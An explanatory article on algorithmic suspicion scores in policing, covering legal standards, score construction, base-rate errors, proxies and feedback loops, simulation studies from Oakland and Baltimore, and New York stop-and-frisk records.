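# Automated suspicion scores in policing: how they can encode stereotypes, and what audits, corrections, human review and legal limits can do

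## What a suspicion score is and which police judgement it replaces

A suspicion score is a number or flag, computed from data about a person, that rates how likely that person is to be involved in crime. Police forces and border agencies get these scores from software that processes arrest records, vehicle movements, payments, travel bookings and, in the newest systems, video and case files. Officers use the scores to help decide whom to watch, question, stop or search. They used to base those decisions on their own observation and experience, and people long complained that stereotypes shaped them. A stereotype is a belief about a group that exaggerates or invents a difference and is applied to the group's individual members. Supporters of the software expect it to reduce the influence of stereotypes, while critics expect it to copy them from old police records and spread them further.

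### From facts to suspicion

In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which means the officer must be able to state specific facts that point to that person. The standard goes back to Terry v. Ohio (1968), reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*. Searching a car without a warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard, which is met when the known facts would lead a reasonably prudent person to believe that the search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime.

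The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ornelas et al. v. United States* (1996) sets out the reasoning behind one such stop. Early one morning in December 1992, Detective Michael Pautz noticed a 1981 two-door Oldsmobile with California plates outside a Milwaukee motel. Drug couriers favoured older two-door General Motors cars because it is easy to hide things in them, and police regarded California as a "source State" for drugs. The motel register showed that an Ismael Ornelas had checked in with another man at 4 a.m., without a reservation. A federal database of known and suspected traffickers listed him and the car's apparent owner by name. When two men came out and got into the car, a second detective questioned them, and a deputy found two kilograms of cocaine behind a panel.

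The Court divided the judgement into two steps. The officer, and later the judge, first establishes what happened before the stop: the age of the car, its plates, the hour of arrival, the database entries. They then use background knowledge to infer whether those facts, as an objectively reasonable officer would see them, amount to reasonable suspicion. The Court observed that a California car at a motel on a transcontinental highway in high summer may mean little, but few travellers from California would pick Milwaukee as a last-minute overnight stop in December, when the average daily high is 31 degrees Fahrenheit and Lake Michigan blocks the way east. The deputy, who had searched about 2,000 cars, saw a possible hiding place behind a loose panel that a layman would put down to wear. The justices told appeal courts to give such inferences due weight, and sent the case back without deciding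 whether the detectives' suspicion had been reasonable.

Computers only helped gather facts for that stop. In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Michael Rich (2016) gave the name "automated suspicion algorithms" to programs that apply machine learning to government data to identify individuals likely to be engaged in crime. A machine-learning program derives its own rules from past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Rich argued that such programs go beyond gathering facts and intrude on the step of inference, which had been "the sole province of human actors". The officer still makes the stop, but the inference that the facts point to crime now comes from software. Whether a court should accept that inference as reasonable suspicion is a separate legal question.

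The two steps are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The federal database listed suspected traffickers as well as known ones, so some of what the Milwaukee detectives treated as fact may have been an earlier investigator's inference. A score can enter an officer's reasoning in the same way. An officer could truthfully list "the system flagged this car" next to the plates and the check-in time, as another fact from before the stop, but the flag already contains the conclusion that the law expects the officer to reach.

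### How an agency builds a score

Designers begin with the training label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. No agency has a list of everyone who committed a crime, so designers use arrests, convictions or seizures as a proxy for offending. This substitution can do harm because police are not equally likely to learn of every crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the likelihood varies significantly with race, sex and age. Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to estimate a person's risk of involvement in gun violence, as victim or perpetrator. Police allegedly treated it as an informal list of suspects, and according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), it actually predicted a person's chance of arrest.

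Designers next choose the features, which are the facts about each person that go into the model. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the US Border Patrol has counted it as suspicious when drivers take backcountry roads, use a rental car or make short trips to the border region. Designers can leave out protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or religion on which the law forbids discrimination. But another feature may still be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode can about race.

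Researchers disagree about which features count as proxies. A risk assessment in the US federal probation system gave Black people higher scores on average. One study attributed 66% of the gap to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely, arguing that criminal history is not a proxy for race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* rejects that reasoning. The answer depends largely on how much a criminal record reflects what a person did and how much it reflects how closely police were watching, which the record alone doesn't show.

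The model combines the features into a score. Some agencies set the weights by hand, assigning a certain number of points for a conviction and another for an arrest. These point systems serve the same purpose but fall outside Rich's definition, which requires machine learning. A machine-learning program works out the weights from past cases. Berman (2020) notes in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* that it can find relationships in data that people would never recognise. It may then be impossible to explain why a particular person scored high.

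The system flags a person when their score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more offenders but also more innocent people, and raising it flags fewer of both. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but the right threshold depends on how many innocent people an agency is willing to stop for each offender it finds.

Last, the agency attaches a police action to the flag, anything from a note in a bulletin to a roadside search. The outcome goes into the records. If the next version of the score uses those records, this creates a feedback loop, in which the score directs police attention and what police find becomes data for the next score.

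### Types of system

Ranked lists score named individuals, many of whom the police already know. The Los Angeles Police Department's Operation LASER gave people points for a violent conviction, a gang affiliation, an arrest for handgun possession and contacts with the police. Patrol officers received bulletins about the "chronic offenders" on the resulting list. The department dropped the programme after an internal audit in 2019. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes a similar programme in Pasco County, Florida, where a person could get extra points for involvement in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. London's Gangs Matrix sorted people into red, amber and green by their likelihood of gang violence. Before 2019, roughly 38% of those on it had a risk score of zero. Software such as PredPol, which marked small areas of a map where property crime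 seemed likely, does not produce suspicion scores in the sense used here because it ranks places, not people.

Flags on travel patterns come from licence plate readers, cameras that record a passing car's plate, location and time. Checking a plate against a list of stolen cars requires no inference about the driver and is an accepted part of police work. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a 2024 US Department of Justice report that calls plate recognition "an increasingly common practice" for identifying vehicles that may be involved in crime. In the newer use, police start without a suspect, and an algorithm examines where a car came from, where it went and which route it took, then flags journeys that fit a suspicious pattern. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026),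 written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against such surveillance, calls this a leap from investigating suspicious vehicles to generating suspicion where none existed. Banks run comparable software on spending and deposits. It may flag, for example, a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report, and the bank can pass the case to the authorities.

Passenger screening applies the idea to everyone on a flight. Airlines send booking and travel details to border agencies, and software checks each passenger against watchlists and rules describing the trips of past smugglers or suspects. US Customs and Border Protection does this through its Automated Targeting System, and EU member states do it under a 2016 directive on passenger name records. A flagged passenger may be questioned or have their bags searched on arrival.

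The newest type uses general-purpose AI models that can read case files or interpret video. Flock Safety, a large US supplier of plate readers, has built OS Investigate, which can connect vehicle scans with case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases. Officers can begin a search without a plate, name or known crime, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which draws on an investigation by *WIRED*. They type requests in ordinary language, and a small group of agencies was testing the tool in August 2026, as Gizmodo's *Flock's new AI tool does much more than track license plates* reports. *WIRED*'s reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through the company's login pages. The files contained prompts and search forms but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers,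 so the safeguards remain unknown.

When police use a general-purpose model, the stages of building a score are partly hidden. The agency may never choose a training label for suspicion. The model's associations come from the enormous body of text and images a company trained it on, and the officer's request takes the place of both selecting features and setting a threshold.

### Scores that advise and scores that decide

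Agencies commonly present a score as advice and rely on human review, a rule that a person must examine a score before anyone acts on it. In Pasco County, analysts reviewed the points before naming anyone a "prolific offender". Inclusion in the Gangs Matrix had no explicit legal consequence, but people on it were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* rightly warns against concluding that the list caused this. Police might have stopped many of the same people anyway, for the conduct that put them on the list.

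In the Border Patrol's programme, an algorithm's advice can become a decision as it passes from one person to the next. According to Tau and Burke, the algorithm flags an unusual pattern of travel "for human inspection". A federal agent who finds the pattern suspicious may then alert local police, and a local officer looks for a lawful reason to pull the car over, such as speeding or tinted windows. This is called a pretext stop, because the officer cites a minor violation but has another reason for stopping the car. Two people have handled the case by then, but the officer at the roadside may have only a tip and no way to weigh the facts behind it.

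One practical test of whether a score has replaced officers' judgement is how often they see a high score and do nothing. If they almost never do, the score determines whether they act, whatever the agency's manual calls it. Even when officers freely overrule scores, the scores determine whose cases they look at. If software flags 10,000 of a million drivers, an analyst reviewing them can clear any of the 10,000, but will not notice anyone the software missed among the other 990,000.

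### Why most flags for a rare crime are wrong

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property being looked for. The hit rate is the share of stops, searches or flags that turn out to be right. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags. People often confuse a low false positive rate with a high hit rate, but when a crime is rare, a system can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

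Suppose that 1,000,000 drivers use a road and 100 of them carry contraband, a base rate of 0.01%. A system catches 90% of the carriers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags. One per cent of the other 999,900 drivers is 9,999 people, all wrongly flagged. Of 10,089 flags in total, 90 are right, a hit rate of about 0.9%. The same system performs very differently as the number of carriers rises:

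| Carriers per million drivers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

The software is the same in every row. A flag that gives police almost no reason to stop a driver in general traffic could be strong evidence about a driver whom other facts had already placed in a high-risk group.

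*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of the tools that US courts use to decide whether to detain people before trial, gives the general rule that at least half of a system's flags will be right only if its likelihood ratio is at least the number of innocent people per true case. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that a system flags divided by the share of innocent people it flags, here 90% divided by 1%, or 90. On the imagined road it would have to be at least 9,999, so a system that still caught 90% of carriers would have to cut its wrong flags from 9,999 to about 90. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of existing pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6. Those tools predict violent rearrest, not smuggling, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the system in the example is more accurate than a real one would be. With a ratio of 6, about one flag in 1,670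 would be correct.

Claims of "accuracy" need the same care. Berman opens her article with a computer model, "80 percent accurate", that predicts that a particular car contains drugs. She explains that this figure is the chance that such a prediction is correct, which is the hit rate. A system that instead classified 80% of carriers and 80% of other drivers correctly would produce 80 correct flags and 199,980 wrong ones on the road above. Software that never flagged anybody would classify 99.99% of those drivers correctly.

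A score is calibrated if people given the same score offend, or are recorded as offending, at the same rate whatever their group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of people scored as having an 80% chance of committing a crime. If the score is calibrated, 80% of them go on to commit one. A calibrated score can still produce unreliable flags. A system that assigned each flagged driver a 0.9% chance of carrying contraband could be perfectly calibrated, but an officer who received only the word "suspicious" would not know how small the chance was.

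Wrong flags can also fall unevenly across groups. If a group made up a tenth of the drivers and a proxy in the model caused half of the 9,999 wrong flags to fall on its members, about 5% of the group's innocent drivers would be flagged, compared with 0.56% of other innocent drivers, even though the overall false positive rate would still be 1%.

### The case for using scores

Berman fairly presents the serious arguments for using statistical evidence, though she concludes that no degree of statistical accuracy is enough to justify a search or stop. Reasonable suspicion is a vague standard that leaves officers and judges a great deal of discretion, which they may use in consciously or unconsciously biased ways. Supporters want to narrow that discretion, and they expect better detection of crime, fewer intrusions on innocent people and less bias.

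A fixed model gives the same score to the same inputs, whichever officer is on duty. The U.S. Supreme Court showed a similar concern for consistency in 1996, when it objected to letting the legality of a stop depend on which trial judge assessed similar facts. Consistency helps only if the rule is sound, because a model that gives too much weight to a proxy will do so every time.

Unlike a hunch, a score can also leave a record. An agency can store the inputs, the threshold and the result of every stop, including the stops that found nothing. Courts rarely see those stops, because a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence only when police have found some. With a full log, an auditor could calculate hit rates and false positive rates for each group and test what happens when a feature is removed. The record is useful only if the agency discloses it. Former officials told Tau and Burke that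 the Border Patrol had tried to keep its plate-reader programme out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details.

On the imagined road, stopping flagged cars would mean fewer pointless stops than stopping cars at random, finding one carrier in 112 cars instead of one in 10,000. But officers already choose which cars to stop, so the score should be compared with the hit rate they achieve by their own judgement. One former official described the Border Patrol's system as a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to develop in the field. A former agent in California claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. That figure would reflect his own selection as much as the software's. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate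 patterns. Outsiders cannot check either account because the number of drivers the programme has affected is unknown.

Some people object to scoring individuals however well it works. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics in Britain to discuss 13 police uses of AI. The participants were open to most of these uses, usually with conditions. But all four groups that returned a worksheet on individual risk assessment and predictive profiling marked it as an unacceptable risk, and they objected more to predicting a person's future offending at all than to how a particular tool did it. The organisers recruited mainly through networks already working on racial disparities in policing, so the result does not measure public or police opinion.

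## Mathematical models and simulations of how a score amplifies a stereotype

A suspicion score amplifies a stereotype when two groups differ more in their scores, or in the police attention that follows, than in their actual offending. Nobody can observe all offending, so researchers build models in which they set the true crime rates and calculate a scoring rule's effects. The results show that amplification can happen and under which conditions, but not how often it happens in a real police force.

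### How people exaggerate a difference

People exaggerate differences between groups even without software. In the model in *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016), people judge a group by the traits that most distinguish it from another group. One example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. People over 65 come to mind first because they are more common in Florida than in the rest of the country, but they make up only about 17% of the state's residents, and its largest age bracket is 19 to 44.

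The model measures how distinctive a type of person is of a group with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of the group who are of that type divided by the share of the comparison group who are. In one version, an observer multiplies the true share of each type by this ratio raised to a power, θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is zero, the observer's beliefs are accurate. As θ increases, the observer gives more weight to distinctive types at the expense of the others.

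Suppose police records list 60 offenders among the 10,000 members of group A and 30 among the 10,000 members of group B. The recorded rates are 0.6% and 0.3%, so A's rate is twice B's. With θ set to 1, an observer comparing the groups doubles A's rate to about 1.2% and halves B's to about 0.15%. The observer therefore believes that A's members are about eight times as likely to offend as B's.

This kind of exaggeration must start from a difference in recorded rates, which psychologists call the "kernel of truth". If the rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the model would predict accurate beliefs. The model also explains why crime stereotypes mislead so badly. More than 99% of both groups have no recorded offence, but the observer focuses on the rare type that sets the groups apart. Bordalo and colleagues also derive a form of confirmation bias, in which people over-react to information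 that fits the stereotype and ignore information that contradicts it, so an officer who thought this way would learn little from fruitless stops.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on groups of everyday objects in a laboratory and on Americans' beliefs about Democrats and Republicans. People exaggerated real differences, as the model predicts, but neither test involved police or crime. They also review earlier studies of beliefs about race. Many of these found roughly accurate beliefs, and others found that people overstated or understated the true differences.

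Software fitted correctly to the records above would output 0.6% and 0.3%, without this psychological exaggeration. It can still amplify a stereotype through its training labels, proxies and feedback loops.

### Biased training labels

Police records can show a gap between two groups that offend at the same rate. If groups A and B each have 10,000 members and 2% of each group offend, each has 200 offenders. If police detect 30% of the offenders in A but only 15% of those in B, the records will contain 60 offenders from A and 30 from B. A model trained on these records can fit them perfectly and still amplify a stereotype, because it gives A's members twice the average score of B's when their real offending rates are equal.

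A calibration check against the same records would show no error, because exactly 0.6% of the people scored at 0.6% have a recorded offence, and the same holds at 0.3%. The check misses the other 140 offenders in A and 170 in B because the police never recorded their offences.

The number of offences police detect can change greatly when they change tactics. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City. After the police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences and shifted enforcement towards public housing in Brooklyn and Queens, these arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A model trained on those arrests would treat the change in tactics as a change in offending.

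Much of what police record comes from the public, and low reporting can skew the records in the opposite direction by making an area look safer than it is. In US survey data from 1973 to 2005 that Isaac cites, victims reported only about 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-White victims were much less likely than White victims to report. In Milwaukee, researchers estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. Both models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crime, whatever the true crime rate. Biased labels can therefore leave a group with too little protection as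 well as too much suspicion.

### Proxies that survive the deletion of race

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent it from giving groups different average scores. The company behind the crime-mapping software PredPol told The Markup (2021) that its algorithm uses no race data and that this rules out the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models. But suppose that, in the two-group example, 80% of group A live in the north of a city and 80% of group B in the south. The north has 54 recorded offenders among its 10,000 residents, and the south has 36. A model that uses only the district scores everyone in the north at 0.54% and everyone in the south at 0.36%. The average score is 0.50% for A's members and 0.40% for B's, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

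Deleting the group label narrowed the gap but did not close it. If 95% of each group lived in its own district, the ratio would be about 1.7 to 1, and adding other features that differ between the groups could bring it closer to the original 2 to 1. Deletion also spreads the error to new people. The 2,000 members of B who live in the north now have a score of 0.54%, although their group's recorded rate is 0.3%.

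Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked named people using eight data points, which did not include race or gender. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) reports that critics nevertheless condemned the police interventions that followed for directing disproportionate attention to African American men. Proxies for race would produce this pattern, but an accurate list would also include more people from a group that faced more danger of being shot, because the list was meant to cover likely victims too. Proving that the score amplified a stereotype would therefore require a measure of risk that did not come from police activity.

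### Feedback loops

Suppose an agency then uses the scores to allocate 2,000 stops. Officers choose people at random within each group, so they find an offender in 2% of stops in either group. If the agency divides the stops in proportion to the records, about 1,333 go to A and 667 to B, and officers find about 27 offenders in A and 13 in B. These new finds have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the records, so they appear to confirm it. If the agency instead makes all 2,000 stops in A, the higher-scored group, officers find 40 offenders in A and none in B.

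The table shows the total number of offenders on record if the agency repeats this and keeps every record. The two groups offend equally throughout.

| Rounds of 2,000 stops | Stops in proportion to records (A / B) | All stops in group A (A / B) | Equal stops (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 |
| 1 | 87 / 43 | 100 / 30 | 80 / 50 |
| 5 | 193 / 97 | 260 / 30 | 160 / 130 |
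| 20 | 593 / 297 | 860 / 30 | 460 / 430 |

Proportional stops never correct the error, although the agency has the evidence to correct it. Dividing finds by stops gives a hit rate of about 2% for both groups (27 in 1,333 and 13 in 667). When every stop goes to A, the agency has no hit rate for B to compare.

A ranked list with a cut-off can work like the rule that sends every stop to A. Even if the records showed 31 offenders in A and 30 in B, A would rank first and receive all the stops. Chapman and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2022 simulation, which Semsar and colleagues describe. They scattered crimes at random over a map, applied PredPol's method and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the effect of feedback. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hot spots to the model's assumptions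 about crime. Semsar and colleagues reply that choosing ten areas leaves the rest without police under any ranking, so the shortage of officers may have caused the hot spots.

### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the long-run outcome of such a loop mathematically, using an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. In their model, one officer covers two areas. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. Another ball of that colour goes into the urn only if the officer finds a crime there. The mix of balls thus determines how likely the officer is to visit each area, and only the area visited that day can gain a ball.

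Even under the model's favourable assumption that officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate, the feedback loop misallocates patrols. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level whose likely range depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, from no patrols in A to all patrols in A. With 60 red and 30 black balls, as in the two-group example, the share of red ends up between about 57% and 76% in 95% of cases. It almost never reaches the correct value of 50%, however long the process runs.

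Ensign and colleagues prove that when the two areas have unequal crime rates, the one with the higher rate eventually receives every patrol. Suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should receive 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts evenly split, 52.4% of the new balls are black, but they also make visits to B more frequent. Once 60% of the balls in the urn are black, about 62% of the new ones will be, and at 90%, nearly 91% will be. The black share is always higher among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share can't settle at any level below 100%.

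That proof concerns the very long run. With rates this close, and leaving chance aside, the number of crimes on record in A would have to multiply about 3.5 billion times before B's share reached 90%. The split becomes extreme sooner if the rates differ more or the system discards old records. In simulations based on Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime and removed each ball with a probability of 1% after every round. The area with more recorded drug crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

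Reports from the public weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not police are present. If reports carry half the weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. It gives the busier of the two Oakland areas about 60%. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Some offences are hardly ever reported. Few people call the police about drugs hidden in a stranger's car, so a score for smuggling would depend almost entirely on what officers discover.

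Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is a different colour from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, this drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In the two-group example with proportional stops, the rule removes two-thirds of the 27 finds in A and one-third of the 13 in B, leaving about nine in each group, which correctly reflects their equal offending. An agency could get the same result by keeping every find and giving less weight to those from heavily policed groups.

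Ensign and colleagues also tested the remedy on PredPol's published algorithm by filtering its input data without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, the unfiltered predictions varied widely between runs and missed the correct ratio, while the filtered ones fluctuated around it. But the filter corrects only for how often police look. If officers search A's members more thoroughly at each stop, the remaining finds are still skewed. The filter also needs some stops in both groups. If all 2,000 stops are of A's members, it discards all 40 finds, leaving the agency with no data to learn from.

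### Harcourt's ratchet and the response to policing

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made a related argument about profiling by human officers. He described a ratchet effect, which Diggit Magazine quotes him defining as a "disproportionality that grows over time" between the make-up of offenders and that of the people the system catches. In his numerical example, a city has a million residents, of whom 200,000 belong to a minority. Eight per cent of the minority and 6% of everyone else offend, so the minority accounts for 16,000 of the 64,000 offenders, or 25%.

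If police direct half of their searches at the minority, its members make up 57% of those caught. If police then take 57% as the minority's share of crime and divide the next searches accordingly, its share of those caught rises to 64%, and after another round to 70%. The urn with unequal rates follows the same arithmetic. Unlike in the two-group example, the groups here really differ, and the loop turns a modest difference into a very large one.

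The gradual climb depends on police treating their own arrest figures as a measure of offending. A force that cared only about successful searches, and whose searches deterred nobody, would search only the minority from the first day. If searches did deter people, the minority's hit rate would fall as searches increased, and the force would stop shifting searches once the two groups' hit rates were equal. A careful police chief could avoid mistaking arrests for offending, but a program that learns from arrest counts without dividing them by the number of searches would make that mistake routinely.

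People's responses to policing also determine whether profiling reduces crime. Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that if the profiled group responds less to policing than others do, profiling it will probably increase crime overall. Suppose police shift stops from B to A in the two-group example. If A's 200 offenders fall to 190 while B's 200 rise to 240 because police stop them less, the total goes up from 400 to 430. If A's members respond strongly and B's hardly at all, the total falls instead.

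Strong deterrence can also halt the feedback loop. If the extra stops cut offending in A from 2% to 1% while B stays at 2%, police find about 13 offenders in each group, from 1,333 stops in A and 667 in B, and the ratio in the records starts moving towards 1 to 1. A's members would still be stopped twice as often as B's, even though they offend at half the rate.

No one has measured these responses well enough to say which case applies. In a review of Harcourt's *Against Prediction*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the argument about total crime as a proof within Harcourt's model but says that nobody knows how strongly real crime responds to policing. Peter Moskos, who also reviewed the book, finds the argument intriguing "more as theory than as practice". Harcourt concedes in the book that data on police searches don't show how groups' offending rates compare or how strongly each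 group responds to policing. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) gives an example of people adapting to a security measure. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more.

### Simulations with records from Oakland and Baltimore

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) tested a predictive algorithm on real police data. To measure drug crime in Oakland independently of the police, they created a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many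 drug arrests as the areas outside them.

They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. This result comes from biased labels, with location serving as a proxy for race, and involves no feedback.

To study feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted locations rose further above the rate elsewhere than it did without the extra crimes. This direction is unsurprising because they assumed that more policing uncovers more crime. They also chose the 20% figure rather than measuring it, so the simulation cannot indicate how quickly feedback would widen this gap in practice.

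The Markup notes that the study used no predictions that a police force had actually received. Critics also questioned the use of drug crime to test PredPol's software. Isaac answers that drug use was chosen because a health survey could serve as an independent check, and he cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. Another weakness is that the estimates place drug users at home, while police may arrest them elsewhere. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where Lum and Isaac worked, responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that dealing is less likely to happen near home. Although the comparison between Black and White residents depends on those estimates, the FAQ adds that the feedback result does not.

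The Baltimore study by Semsar and colleagues, published in February 2026, compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older practice in which police go where recent crimes cluster. It simulated 300 days from January 2019. Each day the program placed 40 or 400 officers, depending on the scenario, and each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there. Detected crimes were added to the next day's data. Half of the scenarios also added a random 40% of all crimes, to represent reports from the public. Each combination was run with all crime records and again with aggravated assaults only, which made eight scenarios for each method.

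When the simulations used all crime records, police attention drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. When they used aggravated assaults, police attention under PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods instead of White ones in the same city. These are trends over time, and Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Where the drift ran against the initial imbalance, it temporarily narrowed the racial gap.

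Hot spots policing also produced feedback loops, so replacing the software with simple crime maps would not remove the problem. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police numbers in five of the eight scenarios and detected the largest share of crime in seven. But it distributed police more unequally across neighbourhoods over time in all eight, and Semsar and colleagues warn that its advantage might not last beyond 300 days.

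The simulation treats the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that happened. It can therefore detect amplification beyond the police records but not the bias already in them, which was the main finding in Oakland. It also assumes that police presence deters no one and that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. Unlike a randomised trial in Los Angeles, it does not test what officers do with a prediction.

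### From places to persons

The urn model and both city simulations rank places, and even their results on race describe who lives in an area, not whom officers stop there. Downtown Baltimore, a mostly White neighbourhood, received the highest share of police in most scenarios, but officers there also meet workers and visitors from elsewhere.

The results can be applied to suspicion scores by replacing the two areas with two groups of people or two patterns of behaviour, such as driving a rental car or one's own car near the border. The feedback loop then occurs only if a higher score leads to more stops, those stops add to the records, the records affect later scores, and no independent source, such as reports from victims, corrects the error. If an agency sets the weights by hand and never revises them, the software cannot learn from biased arrests, but a person's own score may still rise.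 Under a rule like Operation LASER's points for police contacts, even a stop that found nothing could make the next one more likely.

The feedback loop also works differently for people than for places. A neighbourhood has some crime to find almost every week, while repeated stops of an innocent driver may never lead to an arrest. In a learning system, runaway feedback is therefore more likely to affect a feature that many drivers share than a single driver. Arrests of some drivers who match a pattern raise the scores of all the others who match it. Pretext stops could add to this, because an officer who stops a car on suspicion of smuggling and finds a small amount of marijuana may record a success that has little to do with the reason the car was flagged.

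The remedy is also harder to apply to people than to places. An agency needs some data on people with low scores to learn whether the scores are right. It can easily send a patrol car down a quiet street to check a place's score, but checking a person's score would mean stopping someone whom nobody suspects, which the US standard of reasonable suspicion does not allow.

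## Police stop records: how officers' judgement compares with a score

Many police forces record what officers find when they stop someone on suspicion. These records are the best available measure of the officers' judgement that a score would replace. In New York's records, officers who stopped people on suspicion of carrying a weapon were nearly always wrong, and a statistical model could have predicted far better which stops would find one. But the records leave out people whom officers saw but didn't stop, so they are much weaker evidence of how a score would perform on the general public.

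### New York's weapon stops

New York police stopped about 600,000 people under stop-and-frisk in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime, according to *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). *Precinct or Prejudice* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) studies the 2.9 million stops that police recorded from 2008 to 2012. It concentrates on about 760,000 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because the official form records whether the officer found one. The form also lists the time, the place, the person's appearance and the officer's reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge".

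The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight and converts the total into a probability. The model had 7,705 variables, most of them combinations of two features. The researchers fitted it to 301,513 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010, then used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012, using only facts that an officer could have known beforehand. When a stop that found a weapon was compared with one that did not, the model gave the first a higher probability about 83% of the time. Its probabilities also closely matched how often weapons were found, both overall and within racial groups.

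Officers found a weapon in 3% of these later stops. In 43% of all these stops, or about 124,000, the estimated chance of finding a weapon had been below 1%. The weapons were mostly knives, and in 95% of stops the chance of finding a gun was below 1%.

Stops with almost no chance of finding a weapon made up 49% of the weapon stops of Black people, 34% of those of Hispanic people and 19% of those of White people. Across all weapon stops, officers found a weapon in 2.5% of stops of Black people, 3.6% of stops of Hispanic people and 11% of stops of White people.

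Much of this gap came from where police made the stops. Officers acted on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, and most residents of those areas were Black or Hispanic. Across the city, the hit rate for White people was 4.5 times that for Black people, but within the same precinct and type of location it was about twice as high. The researchers estimated that if each Black person stopped had been White and everything else about the stop had stayed the same, the hit rate would have been 3.8% instead of 2.5%. This suggests that officers also needed less evidence to stop a Black person. The data cannot show whether officers knowingly applied a lower standard or overestimated the risk, as someone relying on a stereotype would.

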